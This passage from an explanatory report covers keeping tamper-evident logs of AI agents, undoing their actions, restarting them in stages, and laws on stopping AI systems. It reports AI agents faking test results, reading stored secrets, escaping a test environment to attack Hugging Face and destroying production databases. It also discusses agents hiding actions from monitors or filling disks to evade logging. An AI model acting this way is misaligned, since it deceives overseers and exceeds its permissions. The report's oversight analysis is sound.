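None of these methods can reveal an event that nobody logged. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites a test of the log that an agent's *harness*, the software that runs the agent, keeps about itself. The testers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications. Checking the log's hash chain revealed none of them, while a log kept outside the harness revealed all 28. The hash chain's failure was predictable, since a hash protects only the entries that the harness supplies. Twenty-eight planted errors are weak evidence of how often an outside log would miss a real one.

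One authentic entry can therefore prove that an agent broke a rule, but even an intact log can't prove that it obeyed. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* requires independent records that would show any violation. In the plant, the position sensors can provide these records. If a valve moved at 14:01 and the gateway's log has no matching command, either the gateway never logged the command or the valve responds to something other than the gateway. Checking the hash chain wouldn't reveal either problem.

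Entries can also be false when they are written, like the results that agents faked in OpenAI's tests. Kelsey's email includes the same caveat, that the method works only if the logging computer writes accurate entries.

Isolation can make it hard to tell whether someone has removed the end of a log. In Schneier and Kelsey's design, the computer closes a log by writing a final entry and erasing the last key, so that nobody can shorten the log unnoticed. A computer that suddenly loses power never writes that entry. Its log would look the same if someone had removed the last ten minutes, because the remaining entries would still form a valid chain. An investigator can tell the difference only with a later hash from somewhere else.

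### Leaving a hash with someone outside

A company can regularly send its latest hash to a regulator, an auditor or an insurer. The hash reveals practically nothing about the entries, so the company doesn't have to trust the recipient with confidential data. The more often the company sends a hash, the fewer entries an intruder can remove from the end of the log without being detected. The following figures are for 500 events a second.

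| New hash sent every | Entries at risk | Data sent in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Minute | 30,000 | 4.1 MB |
| Hour | 1.8 million | 69 KB |
| Day | 43.2 million | 2.9 KB |

Before an isolation, the computer can automatically send a hash every minute. In a planned isolation, the crew should send one more just before the cut and get the recipient to confirm it. Once the computer is isolated, a data diode can carry the hashes out.

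A site without a diode can use a courier or a telephone. Schneier and Kelsey describe both and suggest shortening the hash to 20 digits for a phone call. They acknowledge that this does not protect against someone who prepares two logs with the same digits in advance. Finding such a pair would take about 10 billion attempts, which a modern computer can make in less than an hour. A full SHA-256 hash has 64 characters, and two people can read it out and check it in a few minutes. Crosby and Wallach mention publishing hashes in a newspaper, where they are hard to change because so many people have a copy.

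If nothing can leave the site, its computers can record hashes of each other's logs. Anyone who wants to change one log unnoticed has to change the others too. This gives little protection against a person who controls the whole site. The crew can also print a log's hash every hour, or write the log to discs that nobody can erase. Schneier and Kelsey note that cryptography can only detect deletion, and that preventing it takes physical media like these.

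### Ninety days of entries

If the plant is cut off for 90 days and logs 500 events a second at 2 KB each, it needs:

500 × 2 KB = 1 MB a second

1 MB × 86,400 seconds = 86.4 GB a day

86.4 GB × 90 days = 7.8 TB

A hash tree like Crosby and Wallach's, which took about 170 bytes per event, would bring the total storage to 8.4 TB. Speed should not be a problem, since their 2009 prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, including signatures.

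But an average rate can underestimate the storage needed, because an incident usually produces more events than a normal day. If the rate is ten times higher during the first week, that week takes 6 TB, and a 7.8 TB disk is full on day 27 even without the tree. The plant also needs a second copy on another computer in case the first fails.

At the drift of 20 parts per million assumed earlier, a clock is off by about 2.6 minutes after 90 days. The chain still preserves the order of entries within each log. Exchanging hashes can also establish the order between logs. If the gateway's log contains the hash of the sensor log's entry 5,000, the first 5,000 sensor entries must be older than that gateway entry.

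A phone call can help show when log entries were written. A hash that the crew reads out at 9:00 proves that the entries it covers existed by then. If the recipient replies with a random number and the crew logs it, every later entry must date from after the call.

In Schneier and Kelsey's procedure for exchanging hashes, a computer breaks off the exchange if the other's clock seems wrong. If two clocks drift in opposite directions, they move apart by about 3.5 seconds a day. With a tolerance of two minutes, the exchanges would stop around day 35. The tolerance therefore has to allow for the drift over the whole isolation.

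### When the disk fills up

Schneier and Kelsey assume that storage never runs out. An operator preparing for months of isolation can't assume this, and has to decide in advance what the logging computer should do when its storage is full.

| Response | What the operator keeps | What the operator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrite the oldest entries | The latest events | Events before the isolation, which may explain its cause |
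| Drop new entries | The early events | Everything that happens from then on |
| Summarise routine readings | Every command and alarm, plus averages and extremes | Detail within each minute |
| Stop the AI | A complete record of what the AI did | The AI's output |

Summarising should usually come first. Suppose routine sensor readings make up 95% of the data, and the computer replaces each minute of them with a summary one-sixtieth the size. The log then grows by 5.7 GB a day instead of 86.4 GB. If a tenth of the 7.8 TB disk is still free, that space will last 137 days instead of 9. The summary should include the highest and lowest values, so that a brief temperature peak remains visible.

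If the disk is still about to fill, the one-way dependency requires the AI to stop acting, because nobody could check its later actions. Stopping it saves no space if it is already off. Unlike the proposed router agent described earlier, the monitoring layer should keep raising alarms even when it can no longer record them. An agent could also fill the disk deliberately to hide what it does next, so operators should limit how much it can write and reserve space for records of alarms and manual actions.

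Deleting entries normally makes a log look tampered with. Crosby and Wallach avoid this by labelling the entries that the logger must keep and including the labels in the tree's hashes. The logger can then delete other entries and prove that it removed none of the protected ones. In one test, keeping only the events from a single computer removed 98% of the events and 95% of the tree. But the logger can no longer produce some proofs for the deleted stretch, so before the deletion, auditors have to run any checks that depend on those entries.

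### Complete logs and private data

A thief can do more harm with a more complete log. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a complete agent log may contain the full task, the agent's reasoning, personal data it retrieved and details of its access tokens. OpenAI's agents were already reading stored secrets in July, and a log containing passwords would have given them more secrets to read. A log can record which credential an agent used without recording the credential itself.

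Schneier and Kelsey's design can limit which entries an investigator reads. The computer encrypts each entry with its own key, which depends partly on the type of entry. The trusted computer can give an investigator the keys for valve commands, for example, but withhold those for staff messages. The investigator can still check the whole chain, because the computer calculates the hashes from the encrypted entries.

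A duty to delete personal data is harder to reconcile with a log that nobody may change. If a company removes one person's data from a chained entry, the entry no longer matches its hash. One solution is to delete only the key that decrypts the entry, which makes the entry unreadable but keeps the chain valid. This would not work with Schneier and Kelsey's keys, because anyone with the original key can recalculate all the others. The company would need a separate random key for each entry or person, and to delete data it would have to destroy every copy of the relevant key, including any in backups. Whether this counts as deletion depends on the law that applies.

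### Standards for agent logs

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* reports that a centre at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has called for logs that agents cannot tamper with. Several proposals appeared in 2026, and they differ mainly in who writes and keeps the record.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) specifies a common log format with fields for the agent's identity, its action and the outcome. It links the records with SHA-256 hashes and makes signatures optional. The common format would make logs from different companies easier to compare, but a hash chain alone does not stop a harness from leaving something out. *SCITT AI Agent Execution* (Emirdag, 2026) proposes that an independent custodian hold the evidence, because operators can alter logs they control. In *AGTP-LOG* (2026), the platform that supervises the agent signs the entries,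 so the agent can't forge them. A fourth draft would link each action to the user's intention and to whoever authorised it. All four are Internet-Drafts, which are working documents published through the IETF, as is the router proposal.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes placing hashes on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain. The ledger can replace the regulator or auditor who would otherwise hold the hashes, but an isolated plant still needs some way to reach the ledger.

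The most advanced formal standard is ISO/IEC 24970, which covers how AI systems log events. National standards bodies voted on a draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), between November 2025 and February 2026. Adam Leon Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported in June that the standard was still a final draft. StandICT.eu's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, also lists it as a final draft. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gave June 2027 as the planned publication date for the European version.

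A companion draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), relies on ISO/IEC 24970 and adapts it to the European Union's AI Act. It went out for comment in May 2026 and may still change. It covers which events to log, how to store and protect the records, and how to reassess the choice of events over time. None of its headings mentions a loss of connection, so an operator who wants a log to survive 90 days of isolation should specify the storage, the clocks and the outside copy of the hash in the purchase contract.

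## Undoing an isolation and undoing the damage: GitHub, Knight Capital and AI agents

The crew at the chemical plant can learn from an intact log what the AI did before they cut it off. They still have to repair the effects and decide whether the AI may run the plant again. Engineers call both tasks reversibility, but they are separate. Plugging the network cable back in reverses the isolation within seconds but doesn't restore a batch of chemicals the AI ruined. The crew could also correct every setting the AI changed and never reconnect it.

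Repair should usually come before reconnection. If the AI reconnects while its wrong settings are still in place, it will base new decisions on them, and the crew will have more to undo.

### Undoable, compensable and permanent actions

Some actions can be undone exactly. Others can only be compensated for with a further action, and some are permanent.

| Action | Type | Remedy | What may remain |
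|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a file | Undoable | Restore the saved version | Decisions that people based on the wrong version |
| Pay the wrong supplier | Compensable | Ask for the money back | Fees, delay, or the whole loss if the supplier refuses |
| Publish a trade secret | Permanent | Limit further harm | Copies that other people have made |

Whether an action can be undone depends partly on preparation. *GOEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent that deletes an email in an account where it has limited access. If the software saves a local copy first, it can undo the deletion. A delay can also keep a permanent action reversible for a while. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of the hosting company Railway writes that when a customer deletes a project from the dashboard, Railway waits 48 hours before erasing the data.

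*Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes giving each agent task an identifier, which every system the task touches would record. To cancel the task, a coordinating program would restore a snapshot in systems that keep old versions and take a compensating action in those that don't.

A snapshot can erase other people's work, however. Suppose an account holds $500, an agent wrongly adds $100, and a customer then withdraws $30:

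balance = 500 + 100 − 30 = $570

restoring the snapshot gives $500, which loses the withdrawal

subtracting the agent's $100 gives $470, which is correct

Subtraction works here because the two changes are independent. If the customer had withdrawn $550, which only the agent's mistake made possible, subtracting $100 would leave the account $50 overdrawn. *Tracking State Footprints* notes that researchers have studied coordinated rollback within several kinds of system, but not across the mix of files, databases and web services that one agent may change.

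### GitHub, 2018: two databases with different histories

GitHub, which hosts software projects, stores users' comments and other records in groups of databases. In each group, one *primary* accepts changes and several *replicas* copy them. In 2018, the primaries were on the US East Coast. If a primary seemed to have failed, a program called Orchestrator could make a replica the new primary. Copies of Orchestrator ran at several sites, and a majority had to agree to the switch.

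GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018) describes how maintenance work cut the main East Coast data centre off from the network for 43 seconds. Orchestrator's copies on the West Coast and in an East Coast cloud could still reach each other, so they formed a majority and made West Coast databases the new primaries. When the link returned, GitHub's applications began sending changes to the West Coast.

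The East Coast databases held several seconds of changes that had never reached the West Coast, including 954 in one of GitHub's busiest database groups. The West Coast was now collecting changes that the East Coast lacked. Engineers call this a *split brain*. If one user had renamed a project on the East Coast and another had then renamed it on the West Coast, nobody could tell from the databases alone which name was right.

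| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:52, 21 October | The link breaks for 43 seconds and the West Coast takes over |
| 22:54 | Monitoring systems raise alerts |
| 23:07 | Engineers block new software releases |
| 23:19 | They pause website builds and notifications to other services |
| 11:12, 22 October | All primaries are back on the East Coast, but many replicas are hours behind |
| 16:24 | The replicas catch up and the original arrangement returns |
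| 23:03 | GitHub finishes processing the backlog |

GitHub could have recovered sooner by discarding one side's changes, but it chose to keep both sets. It reports that it lost no user data, although staff were still reconciling some changes by hand when it published its analysis. Restoring databases of several terabytes from remote backups took hours. GitHub tested that procedure daily but had never needed to rebuild a whole group of databases that way.

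The usual remedy for a split brain is to withdraw the old side's permission to accept changes before giving it to the new side. This can be done with a *lease*, a permission that expires unless its holder renews it. Suppose the primary has a 60-second lease and renews it every 10 seconds. If it loses contact, it stops accepting changes when the lease runs out. The other site waits until 65 seconds after the last renewal, to allow for differences between clocks, and then takes over. In a 43-second break, the lease would not have expired and the other site would not have taken over. But after a real failure, nobody could save anything for about a minute.

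A lease prevents both sides from accepting changes at once, but it does not recover changes that the old side accepted and never copied. To prevent that loss, the primary has to wait for another site to confirm each change. This is slow across a continent, and GitHub's applications could not handle cross-country delays on most database requests. GitHub's fix was to stop Orchestrator from promoting primaries in another region.

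The chemical plant needs the same rule for its valves. The relay between the controllers and the valves can number each grant of authority. If the AI holds grant 7 and the crew takes over with grant 8, the relay refuses any command marked 7, including one delayed in the network. When the AI returns, the relay stops accepting commands from the backup controller before the AI gets grant 9.

Old commands should also expire. When GitHub restarted its notifications, the system dropped about 200,000 that had passed their time limit, so engineers paused processing and extended the limit. A short limit is safer for commands to a valve, because a command from before the isolation may be dangerous three days later.

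### Knight Capital, 2012: a rollback that spread the fault

GitHub's engineers knew which arrangement they wanted to restore, but staff at Knight Capital, an American broker, restored old software that was the cause of the problem. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the events in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight paid $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings.

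Knight used eight servers to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. The servers still contained an old function called Power Peg. To prepare for a new trading programme, Knight wrote code to replace Power Peg. The setting that had once turned on Power Peg would now turn on the new code.

| Date or time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2003 | Knight stops using Power Peg but leaves it on the servers |
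| 2005 | Knight moves the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and does not retest it |
| From 27 July 2012 | A technician installs the new code but misses one of the eight servers, and nobody checks |
| 1 August, 8:01 a.m. | An internal system starts sending staff emails with the error "Power Peg disabled" |
| 9:30 a.m. | The market opens, and the eighth server sends orders without stopping |
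| Next 45 minutes | Staff look for the fault while the servers keep trading |

Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

The system had sent 97 of the emails before the market opened. Knight had not designed them as alarms, and staff generally did not read them. Senior staff did notice the positions growing at the opening, but their monitoring program gave no automatic alerts, did not show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, which Knight had not connected to anything that could stop the orders. On average, the positions grew by

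$6.65 billion ÷ 45 minutes ≈ $2.5 million a second

so an automatic stop at that limit could have acted within about a second.

Instead, staff uninstalled the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This exposed Power Peg on those servers too, and further orders set off the same fault. Undoing the latest change is often sensible, but it requires a *known-good* target, a version shown to work under present conditions. Power Peg had worked in 2003, but since then Knight had moved its counter and reused its setting.

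Monitoring also has to stay on during a rollback, so a team should never roll back a system and its monitor at the same time. The SEC found that Knight had no control that compared the orders entering these servers with the orders leaving them. Counting both on each server would probably have identified the eighth as the source. If staff had then removed the new code from just one other server, they would have seen from the counts that the fault was spreading.

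Knight could have disconnected the servers without knowing the cause, but staff had no clear guidance on when to do so. The delay cost an average of about $10 million a minute. The trades also affected other traders. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the trading while the price moved by more than 10%. Closing Knight's positions could not correct the prices other traders had already paid.

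### An agent that deleted a live database, 2026

An AI agent made a similar mistake in February 2026 while cleaning up after an earlier error. Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who runs online courses, describes it in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. He was using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources. Terraform keeps a list of the resources it manages in a *state file*.

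Grigorev had moved to a new computer and left the state file, Terraform's list of what it had built, on the old one. Without it, Terraform started building everything again. He stopped it and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied over the old state file so the agent could compare the two sets of resources. The agent replaced the current file with the old one, which listed the live course platform, and then used Terraform to destroy everything in it.

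The command deleted the network, the servers, a database with two and a half years of students' work, and its automatic backups. One table in the database held 1,943,200 rows. Amazon, which hosted the platform, found a copy of the database that Grigorev could not see in his account and restored it 24 hours later.

Grigorev blames himself. He had ignored the agent's advice to keep the new project separate from the live platform, a choice that saved perhaps $5 to $10 a month, and he had let the agent run destructive commands. Now the agent only generates a plan, which he reviews and carries out himself. He also keeps backups that Terraform does not manage. Every night, an automatic job builds a new database from the latest backup and runs a query on it, which tests the restoration as well as the backup.

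Two months later, a single request from an AI agent erased the live data of the startup PocketOS, along with backups on the same storage volume, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. PocketOS's host, Railway, delayed deletions made from its dashboard by 48 hours, but the agent used a different interface, which erased the data without asking for confirmation. PocketOS had to rebuild what it could by hand.

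### Agents designed to undo their work

Patil and colleagues describe GoEx, a system that lets people check an agent's results instead of approving each action beforehand. This is safe only if they can undo a bad result or limit the harm it causes. GoEx offers two kinds of undo for databases and files.

With *versioning*, GoEx keeps the earlier state until the user accepts the change. This strongly guarantees that the change can be undone, but it uses storage or computing time, and other users of a database may have to wait. With *reversal*, a language model writes a second command to cancel the first. Other users can keep working, but the second command may be wrong. For instance, a command to delete a Slack message may delete several if the model gives it the wrong number. GoEx can test the pair of commands on a small copy first, although the model also designs that test.

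If an action can't be undone, GoEx limits what the agent can reach. For example, a user who asks the agent to send a Slack message gives it access to Slack but not to a bank account. Patil and colleagues present a design but don't report how often its undo works.

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, tested a system that repairs faults in cloud services. One agent detects a fault and another diagnoses it, and neither can change anything. A third carries out repairs and a fourth undoes them, and only one of these two can act at a time. STRATUS scores the severity of a fault as

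μ = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L

where A is the number of alerts, V the number of broken service guarantees and L the number of unhealthy machines. The weights w set how much each counts, and a complete crash scores infinity. Each repair has four steps:

1. Record the current state and its severity.
2. Run up to 20 commands.
3. Measure the severity again.
4. Keep the result if the severity is no higher than before, and otherwise undo every command in reverse order.

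In one example, the severity rises from 15 to 22 during an upgrade and then falls to 11, so STRATUS keeps the result. In another, a faulty upgrade raises the severity from 15 to 30, and STRATUS restores the original state. Since no completed repair ends above its starting severity, a series of repairs can't either. A monitor that intervened at the first sign of deterioration would have stopped the successful upgrade halfway.

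The undo made a large difference in a test on 13 simulated faults, using OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

| Version of STRATUS | Faults repaired | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds |
| Repeated attempts without undo | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds |
| Repeated attempts with undo | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds |

Retrying without an undo repaired only one more fault, probably because each failed attempt left the system harder to fix. The best competing agent repaired 6 of the 13. In a second set of 18 faults, STRATUS repaired 9, but eight of those repairs relied on the fact that restarting a component removed the simulated fault. Chen and colleagues warn that this may not work on real systems. Newer models may also need fewer attempts, which would make the undo less important for success, though not for safety.

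The guarantee covers only the state after each repair, so customers may still suffer while the severity is at 30. It does not cover harms outside the formula, such as a leak of confidential data. It also assumes that every undo works perfectly, which Chen and colleagues admit is hard to achieve when a system interacts with the outside world. STRATUS rejects actions it cannot undo and turns some deletions into moves to a backup disk. This might have saved Grigorev's database, but only if STRATUS had recognised the Terraform command as destructive.

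An isolation can also interrupt an agent halfway through a task. *SAFEFLOW* (2025) describes a system that logs each action as complete or incomplete and records which later steps depend on it. After an isolation, responders could use the incomplete entries to find half-finished work. If an agent had entered a wrong price and then used it in three quotes, responders could use the recorded dependencies to find those quotes and leave unrelated work in place.

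### Reconnecting in stages

The procedure below for returning an AI to service in stages combines practices from these cases and designs. It is not an established standard, and its numbers are only examples.

Before the first stage, the operator finds out why the isolation was necessary, replaces any credentials the AI may have exposed and deletes its waiting commands. The AI should also receive current data from the plant before it can send any commands. If the crew lowered a temperature setting from 60°C to 50°C during the isolation, an AI that still has the old value may treat the new setting as an error and change it back.

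| Stage | What the AI may do | Evidence needed to move on | Who approves the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe only | Read data, without credentials that can change anything | Its readings and forecasts match independent sensors, and it does not try to act | Plant manager, once investigators have explained the cause |
| Propose | Suggest actions for a person to check and carry out | A set number of proposals without a dangerous one | Plant manager and safety engineer |
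| Act within limits | Take undoable actions, and compensable ones up to a cap | No breach of the limits, and successful tests of the undo and the stop | Plant manager and safety engineer |
| Full authority | Do what it could before the isolation, under the same monitoring | Continued good results | No further move |

The team that maintains the AI should supply evidence but not decide when to restart it, because the team has an interest in a quick restart. Before an incident, the plant needs to name the people who will decide, along with deputies for nights and holidays. If the plant judges its own restart conditions, as OpenAI did, giving the safety engineer a veto makes those conditions harder to relax.

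The AI should move back a stage automatically, losing authority as soon as it breaches a limit or its monitor fails, and only people should be able to restore that authority. Regaining control should be harder than keeping it, as with the Simplex pendulum.

Returning an AI to full authority can require a lot of evidence from the proposal stage. If 300 independent proposals contain no dangerous one, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, by the 3/n rule used earlier for OpenAI's tests. At that rate, an AI that takes 200 actions a day could take two dangerous ones a day, so the limits in the next stage have to be tight enough for the plant to survive them. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes 3,000 clean proposals, or 15 days at 200 a day. Reviewers may start approving proposals without reading them, so the safety engineer can insert a few deliberately bad ones and count how many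 the reviewers catch.

Some isolations don't justify this much work. If the AI went offline because its power supply burned out, and its software matches a trusted copy, the crew might complete the first two stages in one shift. If the AI opened valves without being told to, and nobody can explain why, it should stay in the first stage no matter how accurate its readings are.

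## What laws require when an AI system is stopped

The staged return described above goes further than AI laws. Most cover the switch that stops a system but little of what happens afterward. *The Law of Stop* surveys 40 legal and policy texts on AI from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements on stopping, and none fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system may run again.

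The table compares the EU's AI Act with the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, the ideas that California has asked experts to study, and an amendment that the campaign group PauseAI UK (2026) drafted for a British bill. Only the AI Act is law. For each, the table shows whether there must be a way to stop the AI, whether monitoring must continue afterwards, whether anyone must keep records, whether the service must continue without the AI, and who may order the restart.

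| | Way to stop | Monitoring after the stop | Records | Service without the AI | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Required for high-risk systems | Not specified | Logs for at least six months, and incident reports | Backup plans are optional | Not specified |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Required of large developers | Not required, though officials check that the company obeyed | Incident reports, and a preserved model and telemetry after a government order | For officials to consider | Not specified |
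| California's ideas | Under study | Not listed | Wider incident reporting, under study | Not listed | Not listed |
| PauseAI UK's amendment | Required for essential services | Not specified | Test results | Required | Not specified |

### A stop and a restart in June 2026

A government can also stop an AI system without an AI law. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. *The Law of Stop* cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down.

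The government cited a demonstrated way to bypass the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national security finding. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, and that other public models had similar abilities. It then trained a classifier to block the method and restored access in stages. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

This restart happened in steps and depended on evidence, but the two sides had to work out the process as they went. The stop also affected customers whose own systems were not at fault. Mythos 5 was available only to a small group, including infrastructure providers and network defenders, and any safety monitor they had built on it would have stopped too.

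### The EU AI Act

The AI Act reserves its strictest duties for *high-risk* systems, which include safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity. Its recitals, which explain the law's aims, mention systems that monitor water pressure. If a water company buys an AI system that monitors pressure and can shut a main, the Act gives some duties to the *provider*, which developed the system, and others to the *deployer*, the water company.

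Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it while it is in use and interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". The Act doesn't define that state. If the system controls a water network, closing the main might limit the leak from a burst pipe but leave a hospital without water, so what counts as safe depends on the network as well as the software. *The Law of Stop* adds that the requirement leaves open who may stop the system and when, what to do if it resists, and who is accountable if nobody acts in time.

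Under Article 26, the water company must monitor how the system operates and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the company has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use of the system and inform the provider and the authorities. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life.

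Both articles concern monitoring the AI, not the pipes, so if the pressure display stopped working when the company suspended the AI, as in the chemical plant, that alone would not breach either article.

The Act is more specific about records. Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically, including events that help people identify risks. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. Six months could be too short after a long isolation. If the company kept the AI disconnected for three months, it could delete the entries from the day of the cut only three months after reconnecting it. These articles also don't specifically require an outside copy or any of the methods described earlier for detecting changes to a log.

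Article 73 normally gives the provider up to 15 days after learning of a serious incident to report it, but only 10 if someone has died and two if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. The provider must also investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes. This protects evidence from a hasty repair without delaying the repair much, because the provider does not have to wait for permission.

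The Act does not require the water company to be able to operate without the AI. Article 15 requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and lets providers achieve this through redundancy, "which may include backup or fail-safe plans". A second copy of the same model would be a form of redundancy, even though it would have the same flaws.

The articles on suspending a system do not specify who may end the suspension. If the provider's repair substantially modifies the system, the system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system must pass before sale. But if the company's staff find nothing wrong and no authority has intervened, they can switch the system back on the same day.

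The EU postponed the high-risk rules in a package of changes that took effect on 27 July 2026 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as the pressure monitor, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

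Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. It covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power at market prices. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), acting through CISA, would have to require these companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off some or all of its users, and shut it down.

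DHS could order a company to act once a "covered incident" occurs. Covered incidents include an AI system interfering with a shutdown instruction, concealing its actions from a monitor, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage through unintended conduct. An AI that disables its monitor could therefore give DHS grounds to order the AI shut down. But if the monitor crashed on its own, the company could leave the AI running, which would violate the one-way dependency.

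After an order, the company must preserve the model's *weights* (the numbers it learned in training) and its telemetry (the data it produced about its operation). It must also notify users where practicable and confirm that it has obeyed. DHS then verifies compliance through an audit, telemetry, an inspection or another forensic review. This covers part of the first job after an isolation, checking that the system stays isolated, but the bill requires no monitoring after that check. The company must preserve evidence only if the government issues an order. If a company stops its own model, as OpenAI did in July, the bill requires it only to report the incident within 15 days of learning of it.

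When DHS writes the detailed rules, it must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. It must also consider requiring companies to be able to move dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version of the model, but it doesn't have to impose that requirement. An earlier version may be a poor backup, since OpenAI had to shut down a whole family of models after the July incident.

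The bill lets companies contest an order but doesn't specify when an order lapses or what evidence would justify a restart. A company has 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, and DHS has five days to decide. If DHS doesn't answer, the request fails. The order stays in force throughout this process, which can take a week. The company also has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order.

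The bill does not require companies to test the switch, and a technical defect doesn't count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovery. A switch could therefore be broken for a year without penalty if nobody discovered the fault.

The fines might not deter the largest companies. DHS could fine a company up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. A company that earned $50 billion a year from a model would make

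$50 billion ÷ 365 = $137 million a day

so leaving the model on could bring in almost seven times the maximum fine. DHS could also refer the matter to the Attorney General, who could ask a court to intervene.

The bill may not have covered the July attack on Hugging Face. The draft text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the incident. Its definition of a covered incident excludes events within "red-teaming or other structured testing". The agents were taking a test but had escaped from the test environment, so lawyers could argue for or against applying the exclusion. The research model behind most of the activity might also fall outside the bill, because OpenAI was not offering it to anyone. DHS could at least partly close these gaps, because the bill requires it to update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year.

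### Other American proposals

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in every advanced AI model sold in the United States and let the companies decide whether to use it. On 16 September 2026, he asked the Senate to fast-track the bill, a request that any one senator can block. Senator Rand Paul objected, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced a House bill with the same name on 24 September.

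The Stop Rogue AI Act, which lawmakers from both parties introduced on 15 September, would instead have NIST develop standards, guidelines and best practices for controlling AI agents, according to *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026). These standards could cover what monitors must do after a stop, if NIST chose to include it.

None of these bills seemed close to passing. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* on 16 September that the chance to act before the midterm elections was "essentially shut". Stanciuc (2026) found no timetable for a vote in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. In mid-November, Feldgoise and colleagues still described the kill switch measures as proposals.

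California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order on 18 September. It gave officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to state law, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. The order does not require anyone to install a kill switch. The Governor of California's office (2026) announced the experts on 23 September. In 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of some powerful models to be able to shut them down fully and promptly. He now says that the term "kill switch" "means a lot of things, depending on who you talk to", as The Tribune's *California Governor issues Executive Order to hasten AI safeguards and “kill-switch” framework* reports.

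Two of the ideas under study, listed in Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026), would fill gaps in the federal bill. An independent organisation would continually verify that the kill switch works, which could expose hidden faults. The state would also expand its definition of a critical safety incident to include losses of control like the Hugging Face attack.

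### The British amendment

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill concerns the computer systems behind essential services. An attempt to add an AI kill switch to it failed, but the bill already contained a related power. Section 43 of the January 2026 version let a minister direct a company to remove, disable or modify equipment when a security compromise threatened national security.

In written evidence to the committee examining the bill, PauseAI UK argued that a company ordered by a minister to disable its AI might be unable to, because nothing required it to have built a way of doing so. The minister also had to consult the company first, as far as was reasonably practicable. PauseAI UK considers this too slow for a system that acts at machine speed, though "reasonably practicable" may let the minister move faster in an emergency.

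PauseAI UK considers the lack of a fallback just as serious. If turning off an AI would black out a service, its operator has a reason to leave the AI running and hope for the best. A simple model shows how strong that incentive can be. Let p be the probability that a suspected fault is real, H the harm it would do if the AI kept running, and C the cost of stopping. If a stop would prevent all the harm, it is worthwhile when

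p × H > C, or p > C/H

Suppose H is £10 million. If stopping the system would shut down the whole service and cost £4 million, the operator would stop it only if the fault was more than 40% likely to be real. If a basic service could continue and the stop cost £400,000, the threshold would fall to 4%. A fallback therefore makes it reasonable to stop early, even when the alarm may be false.

The group's amendment would require operators of essential services to do four things:

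- identify the functions that must continue
- be able to run them in a reduced mode if a machine learning system becomes unavailable or needs isolating
- be able to disable or isolate that system, on their own judgement or on a regulator's instructions
- test these abilities periodically and report the results to the regulator.

The second duty applies whatever the reason the AI is unavailable, so it would cover a supplier's failure or an order like the one Anthropic received in June. The bill already required regulators to consider whether an operator could buy an equivalent service elsewhere. That helps with the next contract, but a hospital that loses its AI has to keep treating patients while it looks for a new supplier.

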